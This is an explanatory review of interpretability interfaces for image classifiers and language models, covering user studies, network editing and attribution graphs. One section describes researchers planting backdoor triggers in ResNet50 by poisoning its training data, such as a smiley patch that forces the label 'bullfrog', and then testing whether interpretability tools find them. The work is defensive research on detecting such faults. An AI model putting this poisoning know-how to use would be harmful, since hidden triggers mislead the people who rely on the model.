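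Mackinlay's expressiveness criterion, applied strictly, would rule out nearly everything in the article, because almost every display leaves out some of the activations. The article's standard, that an interface should not mislead its users, is similar but weaker and much harder to check. Mackinlay's program had the data table and an exact list of the facts a chart should convey. Nobody has such a list for the synthetic image of a channel, because the user is still trying to find out what the channel responds to. To check that an interface doesn't mislead, a designer therefore has to test it with people and with the network instead of inspecting a specification.

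### Lens

In 2023, Fel and colleagues built an interface from similar pieces that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fel and Serre, in *LENS Project*, present Lens as the result of several papers and as evidence that concepts, attribution and feature visualization complement one another. Each class has its own page, which explains how ResNet50 recognizes it. According to *LENS Method*, the site's guide, the procedure for a class has these steps:

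1. Collect the ImageNet photographs that the network assigns to the class.
2. Use CRAFT to find concepts, which are directions in the last layer before the class scores.
3. Make a synthetic image for each concept with MACO.
4. Calculate how much each concept contributed to the class score of each photograph.
5. Place the photographs on a plane so that those with similar contributions are close together, and colour each by its most important concept.

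The fourth step is reliable because the class score is a weighted sum at that layer. The site also shows each concept's average contribution as a percentage of the total score. These percentages are easy to misread if some contributions are negative. For example, contributions of 3, 2 and −1 add up to 4, so their shares are 75%, 50% and −25%.

The map of photographs lets users compare the concepts behind the network's predictions across a whole class. Fel and colleagues summarize each concept with two numbers. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one, and reliability is the network's accuracy on the photographs where it is. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the photographs. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The concepts also help explain mistakes.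 The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. An interface for a single photograph could explain one of these mistakes but would not show that it was part of a pattern.

In the grammar's terms, the substrate of Lens is the photographs and one late layer, which it divides into concepts. The content is attribution, and the style combines synthetic images with a scatter plot. Using photographs as a substrate is close to the 2018 proposal, but Lens shows which photographs the network classifies for similar reasons and doesn't estimate which ones caused it to learn those reasons. Because it uses only one layer, it also can't show how the network builds a concept from simpler parts. Serre Lab has reused the design for a classifier of plant families, showing the ten most important concepts for each family.

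The paper that presents Lens does not cite the 2018 article. It reuses the pieces without the grammar, and its combination of feature visualization with attribution seems to have come from a similar complaint. As *CRAFT* puts it, heatmaps show "where" a model looked but not "what" it saw there.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Language models extend a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at Anthropic to show the intermediate steps by which such a model arrives at its next token. To make a graph for one prompt, they proceed as follows:

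1. Train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the neurons output from what they receive. Only a small number of its features are active at a time.
2. Run the prompt and make a node for every active feature at every token, as well as for the tokens and the possible outputs. Add "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
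3. Calculate the direct effect of each node on every later one.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.
5. Label the remaining features by reading passages of text that activate them, and group related features by hand into "supernodes".

The effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. This is activation times gradient again, as in the 2018 article, but there the gradient only approximated a curved function. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the parts of the model that would make the connections between features nonlinear, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the effects that reach it. They did this on purpose, because they regard even the best ways of dividing credit in a nonlinear network as questionable.

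The fixed parts include attention, which moves information between tokens, and a graph doesn't explain why attention moved something. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that follows the option "(b)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs.

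Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much information is lost when a graph is made small enough to read. Their score reflects how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than from errors or removed nodes. For one prompt, the score fell from 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes to 0.70 for 55 nodes and 0.58 for 27. Olah and colleagues had described the trade-off between manageable size and lost information, but their interfaces did not show such a score.

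Grouping features into supernodes is the least systematic part of the method. When the model completed the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because all that mattered for this prompt was that the word starts with D. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Two researchers might therefore draw different supernodes for the same prompt, whereas NMF is a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat. But NMF groups channels by whether they fire together, while a person can group features by their role.

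The researchers then test the graph by changing the model's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from the successes.

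In the grammar's terms, the substrate is every layer of the model, divided into features at each token. The content is attribution, and the style is a diagram of connected nodes with labels and passages of text. The passages follow the article's advice to illustrate units with examples natural to the medium, such as synthetic images when the medium is photographs. Removing nodes is a filter. However, the grammar has no place for the error nodes or the experiments on the model, both of which make the graphs more trustworthy. The substrate is also supposed to be the network itself, but here it is partly a substitute. When run on its own, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases.

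*Circuit Tracing* mentions neither the grammar nor the 2018 article. Olah and Carter worked on both papers, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence, but the later paper justifies its choices with research on language models. Like the team behind Lucid, the researchers made their tools public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode have since collaborated on replications and extensions, published on Neuronpedia.

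## Whether the combined interfaces help people understand a classifier

To understand a classifier, in the sense that matters for these interfaces, is to be able to do something with it that one couldn't do before. Three abilities are worth keeping apart:

- Predicting decisions: someone who has studied the display should be able to tell which label GoogLeNet will give a new photograph, including one it gets wrong.
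- Foreseeing the effect of a change: they should know roughly what happens to the Labrador score if someone covers the puppy's ears or deletes the floppy-ear channels.
- Finding a fault: if GoogLeNet relies on the lawn to recognize Labradors, they should notice this without anyone telling them to look for it.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who learns that a network labels anything on snow a wolf will predict its outputs well, but may not know whether it responds to the texture of snow or just to the color white, and so can't predict how it will classify images with white sand.

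People can find a display clear or attractive without understanding the classifier. In a 2026 study of six vision models, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although they located and described those features less accurately than any other model's.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues say that an interface should not mislead its users. That standard is not enough, because even a blank screen would meet it. They also reported no user study. The article did have expert readers on attribution. Distill lists Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain and one anonymous reviewer, with Justin Gilmer as acting editor. Yan had helped to develop integrated gradients, and Gilmer helped to publish the randomization test for heatmaps later that year. Finding out whether ordinary users would learn anything true from the displays still takes an experiment.

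### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned the ability to predict decisions into a score. A simple linear classifier counts as interpretable, they argue, because a person can work out what it will answer. They therefore treat the person as a "meta-predictor", who learns to predict the predictor:

1. Show the participant five photographs, each with the classifier's label and an explanation.
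2. Take the explanations away and ask which label the classifier gives to seven new photographs.
3. Do both steps twice more.

The explanations disappear during the test because they might give the answer away. A heatmap that secretly encoded the label would let people score 100% and teach them nothing. The score compares people who had explanations during training with people who saw only the photographs and the labels:

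$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and gave each only one kind of explanation, so about 30 people saw each kind in each of three tasks.

In the task with huskies and wolves, the classifier was a GoogLeNet that the researchers had trained on biased photographs so that it decided by the background. It misclassified half the photographs in the task, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf didn't help. In the second task, a network sorted leaves from two plant families, which the researchers had picked because the outline of the leaf doesn't distinguish them. The third task used ResNet50 with kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses, and again half of its answers were wrong.

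Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heatmap. For the huskies, Grad-CAM scored 1.34, meaning people got about 82% of the answers right instead of 62%. For the leaves, the best heatmaps scored 1.13. For the foxes, none did better than no explanation. Another group saw heatmaps that marked only what catches the eye in a photograph and had nothing to do with the classifier. These scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the gains for the huskies and the leaves probably didn't come only from people paying more attention when they had something extra to look at.

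Gradient times input, the pixel version of the 2018 article's formula, was one of the weaker methods, with scores of 1.06, 1.05 and 0.95. Grad-CAM, which did best on the huskies, works on a hidden layer, as the article's interfaces do. This mildly supports moving attribution away from the pixels, though Grad-CAM had no such lead on the leaves.

The researchers then looked for why heatmaps help in some tasks and not in others. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes look. When a heatmap marks the background and one background is snow and the other grass, people can see the difference. When it marks the heads of two foxes, people learn where the network looked but still don't know what about the head decided the label. Simplicity, estimated from how small a heatmap becomes when compressed, seemed to matter for the huskies but not clearly elsewhere. Faithfulness,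 measured by how fast the class score falls when one removes the pixels a heatmap marks as important, did not explain why some heatmaps helped more, and the methods that did well on it were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

Olah and colleagues had built their interfaces to fill this gap by showing what a layer detected at the place that mattered. If the explanation is right, also showing people what the layer detected should help them most with the foxes.

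### Adding "what" to "where"

The closest test of this idea is in *CRAFT*, which used the same three tasks and scoring. The method finds concepts by matrix factorization, estimates how much each one matters to a class, and marks where each appears in a photograph.

To estimate importance, it multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the class score. It repeats this many times and calculates a quantity called the total Sobol index:

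$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid m_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$Y$ is the class score and $m_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the concepts except $i$. The index is the share of the variance in the score that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ is free to vary. Because it varies the concepts together, it can credit two ear concepts that are each enough on their own, while the 2018 formula may not. However, the index has no sign. If $Y = 3m_1 - m_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, and they don't show that the second concept counts against the class.

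To find where a concept appears, CRAFT calculates how the concept's strength would change with each pixel. Because the strengths come from an iterative fitting procedure, CRAFT derives this from the mathematical conditions that the finished fit must satisfy, rather than by simple differentiation. It then uses Grad-CAM to draw a heatmap for each concept.

One of CRAFT's examples is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50 labeled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT identified were dirt and the kind of ski pants people wear to clear snow from a driveway. This explanation is satisfying, but it could be checked further, for instance by changing the astronaut's trousers in the photograph.

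The table shows the scores on the three tasks:

| What people saw during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best of the six heatmaps | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Concepts and where they appear | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For the huskies, people who saw both the concepts and their locations correctly predicted about 94% of the classifier's answers, compared with 85% for concepts alone and 82% for the best heatmap. This is the best evidence that people learn something about a classifier from seeing concepts and locations together that they don't learn from either alone.

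The evidence for the leaves is much weaker. The lead of 1.15 over 1.13 is about one percentage point of accuracy, too small to mean much with roughly 30 people in each group.

The fox result counts against the researchers' theory that heatmaps fail because they lack the "what". People who saw CRAFT's explanations, which supply it, got 52% right, close to chance, while people who saw no explanations got 60%. The experiment doesn't show why. The crops for "fox's head" may look much the same for both species, which would make the concept as uninformative as the heatmap. Fifteen training photographs may be too few for people to learn a subtle rule. Or the network may use differences people don't see. Thomas Fel pursues this last possibility in *Sparks of Explainability*, where one of his two hypotheses about why heatmaps fail is that models need to reason more as people do. He trained models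 to imitate human explanations as well as to get the label right, and their accuracy improved.

The 2018 article uses the labels "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", which are easy to tell apart. Deciding between "Labrador retriever" and "golden retriever" would be harder, and no published score shows that a combined display helps people do it.

CRAFT also differs from the 2018 interfaces in ways that probably helped participants. Its concepts come from many photographs, so participants could see the same concept several times and learn a rule from it, whereas the neuron groups of Olah and colleagues each fit only one photograph. CRAFT illustrates concepts mainly with crops of real photographs, so its score of 1.53 provides little evidence about synthetic images.

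The same paper tested whether the concepts are consistent. Participants saw five crops from one class, four from the same concept and one intruder. Machine learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When CRAFT split a concept into finer ones using an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the gain for laypeople was statistically significant. A concept that passes this test is consistent enough for a person to recognize, but it may not help that person predict the classifier's output.

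### Deciding whether to believe a label

People often want an explanation to help them decide whether a classifier's label is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether explanations help with this in a study of 320 laypeople. Each participant saw a photograph with the label and confidence that the classifier ResNet34 gave it, and answered whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. A third of the photographs were ones the classifier got right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were images the researchers had altered slightly to fool it.

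On ImageNet, people were right 72.4% of the time with no explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 76.1% with the three photographs. On a harder set with only dog breeds, they did best with no explanation (61.7%), slightly worse with Grad-CAM (60.6%), and worst with the three photographs (57.2%).

The researchers also included a heatmap that marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, and it did about as well as Grad-CAM in both sets. On the unaltered ImageNet photographs alone, people with heatmaps did beat the classifier by itself, by 6 to 8 points. But the heatmap made without the classifier also helped, so at least some of this benefit can't come from understanding the classifier.

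A person can also do this task without understanding the network, just by knowing what a lorikeet looks like. There is still reason to be cautious about the puppy example, because explanations helped people least in telling dogs apart and sometimes made them worse at it.

### Checking a reading by editing the network

*Understanding RL Vision* tested the ability to predict the effect of a change. Hilton and colleagues built an interface for their CoinRun network that plays back a game and colours the objects that raise the network's estimate of its chance of success ("good news") or lower it ("bad news").

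The trained network failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air, and the network, which has no memory, steered into it. The researchers also found moments when the network detected objects that weren't there. It once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, which raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single frame. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show what the interface can do at its best.

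The edits to the network are stronger evidence. To blind the network to a group with the direction $v$, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that each activation vector $a$ reaches that layer as

$$a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

which is the vector without its component along $v$. If $v = (1, 0)$, an activation vector of $(5, 3)$ becomes $(0, 3)$. The researchers blinded the network to buzzsaws and, in a separate edit, to enemies moving left. These are the percentages of 10,000 levels that each version lost to each hazard:

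| Version of the network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The losses rise where expected based on the labels. The smaller rise for enemies moving right is not necessarily a mistake, since enemies in the game can turn around.

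The edit made the network only partly blind to buzzsaws. It did about 39% as much damage as making the saws invisible, and repeating the procedure raised that to around 50% before it started to harm other abilities. A user could easily have mistaken the group in the interface for the network's only way of detecting buzzsaws.

Hilton and colleagues wanted to illustrate the groups with synthetic images, as the 2018 article did, but on CoinRun the procedure produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. They changed the amount of jitter, penalized extreme colours, tried other optimization targets and retrained the network on randomly generated graphics, but none of this helped noticeably. Their explanation is that the game is visually simple enough for the network to recognize objects from small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts, they say, work on real game screens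 but behave unpredictably when the optimization searches among all possible images.

The researchers instead used the patches from real game screens that activated each group most strongly. These patches can mislead too. The group that responds to coins also responds to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the character's speed. The researchers therefore made a second version that shows the strongest example for each position on the screen.

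Even so, the researchers could interpret only one of the network's five convolutional layers well. They suspect that interpretable features appear where the training data are varied enough, which they call the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun varies where objects are placed but not how they look. To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. The average was 20% with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. They still call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and their figures show that such judgments are unreliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%.

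If the hypothesis is right, GoogLeNet may suit these interfaces partly because ImageNet is so varied. A classifier trained on a few thousand X-rays from one hospital might then be much harder to understand, and it is the kind people would most want to check.

### Faults that researchers planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain what faults an ordinary classifier has, so nobody can tell whether an explanation reveals them all. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault and checking whether people find it.

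Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a network had learned this shortcut, they added the same feature to images it had assigned to other classes and measured the share that it then assigned to the targeted class. They kept networks for which this share was above 85% and compared them with normal networks for which it was below 10%.

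The researchers then tested heatmaps, TCAV, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction. When they knew what sign to look for, heatmaps and TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did worse on the blur. When they looked only at images without the sign, as somebody who had never heard of it would, no method reliably distinguished faulty networks from normal ones. Heatmaps also falsely suggested that a normal network relied on the sign.

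In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who had to discover the sign on their own. Among people warned that there might be such signs, only TCAV helped, and only when the sign was visible.

The experiment tested the pieces separately, and a combined interface might do better. A synthetic image of a channel that responds to hospital tags could show a tag even if none of the images the user opens contains one. But the 2018 interface chooses which channels to display by their attribution in the current image. In an X-ray without a tag, the tag channel has zero activation and therefore zero attribution, so the interface leaves it out. To find it, the user would have to browse all the channels in the layer.

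*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this negative result, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a single score for comparing heatmaps, concepts and influential examples, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had to use a different measure for each. But a better score would not show whether people can use the explanations, and the participants in Adebayo's 2022 study mostly could not.

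*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the 2018 combination. The researchers planted 12 faults in ResNet50 by altering a small part of its training data, so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong label. The network labels images with a smiley-face patch "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases, piggy banks with a jellybean texture "ruler" in 96%, and photographs containing a fork "cicada" in 30.8%. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the faults.

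The first test was whether 16 attribution methods, given an image that contained the trigger, would mark the trigger in their heatmaps. Even with this advantage, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

They also tested seven methods that generate images from scratch, and asked people to identify the trigger from the results. Four of the seven were versions of feature visualization, and two of those four visualize only selected neurons. These two double the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, average the effect on the targeted class over many photographs, and visualize the ten neurons with the largest positive effect. In that layer, this is channel attribution with synthetic images for the top channels, which is almost the same method as in the 2018 interfaces.

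The images were more useful than the heatmaps because they could reveal something about a trigger without any photograph that contains it. But another method, which adjusts the internal settings of an image generator until the generated patch fools the network, worked best on average. Olah and colleagues had avoided generators, but a generator helps make the picture recognizable, and for finding planted faults this benefit seems to have outweighed the drawbacks.

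Casper and colleagues are cautious about the method that did best in their benchmark. People often find machine-made images hard to describe, and even when they recognize an object in one, the network may be responding to something else in the image. The researchers therefore developed another method, which searches for real photographs to paste into other photographs. Their benchmark is also biased, because networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly. Natural faults, such as a reliance on lawns, may be weaker and harder to find.

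### Intuitions and claims that could fail

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos raise a broader objection in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They argue that interpretability research relies too heavily on intuition, which risks "illusory progress" and in some cases has already led to it. Their examples are methods that visualize which parts of an input are important and methods that measure what single neurons mean, the two kinds of method that the 2018 article combines.

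The claim "GoogLeNet recognized the Labrador by its floppy ears" is hard to falsify. If the floppy-ear channel comes first in the list, one can take that as confirmation, and if fur comes first, one can say that the network uses fur as well. A claim that is easier to falsify is that, in most photographs of Labradors, setting the floppy-ear channels of mixed4d to zero lowers the Labrador score more than setting other equally active channels to zero. Checking this takes a few minutes of computing.

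Others had the same complaint. In the forum post *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, a researcher in AI for medical imaging recalls reading the literature in early 2020 and being discouraged by how many people made up "just-so" stories after the fact about the pictures their methods produced. The researcher favours the circuits approach, which traces how neurons connect through the weights. Olah and some of his co-authors moved on to this approach after 2018, so they may have agreed with their critics about a good deal.

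The usual reply is that interfaces are meant to suggest hypotheses, which experiments then test. This has worked several times. Adding a baseball to an image made GoogLeNet classify it as a shark, editing a CoinRun network made it fail to detect certain hazards, and Anthropic's researchers changed a language model's answer by replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California.

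The reply is reasonable, but Olah and colleagues claimed a little more. They wrote that their opening figure, which compares the dog label with the cat label, lets people "evaluate hypotheses" about why one class scored higher. Attributions can make such a hypothesis more or less plausible but can't settle it, because they are themselves estimates that may be wrong.

A method that suggests hypotheses should also be judged by the share that hold up when tested, compared with the guesses people would make without it. Successful examples can't show this, because researchers rarely publish the guesses that failed. The groups without explanations in the experiment on foxes and huskies allow this comparison, as does a classifier with planted faults. By that measure, the techniques combined in 2018 have a mixed record, with a clear gain for huskies, a small one for leaves and none for foxes.

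Who is using the display also matters. Hilton and colleagues could edit the network and count how often it hit a buzzsaw. Olah and colleagues hoped that interfaces would also serve people concerned with safety and fairness, but many of them will have to accept or reject a label without being able to run an experiment. They have to act on what the interface shows and can't treat it as a hypothesis to test later.
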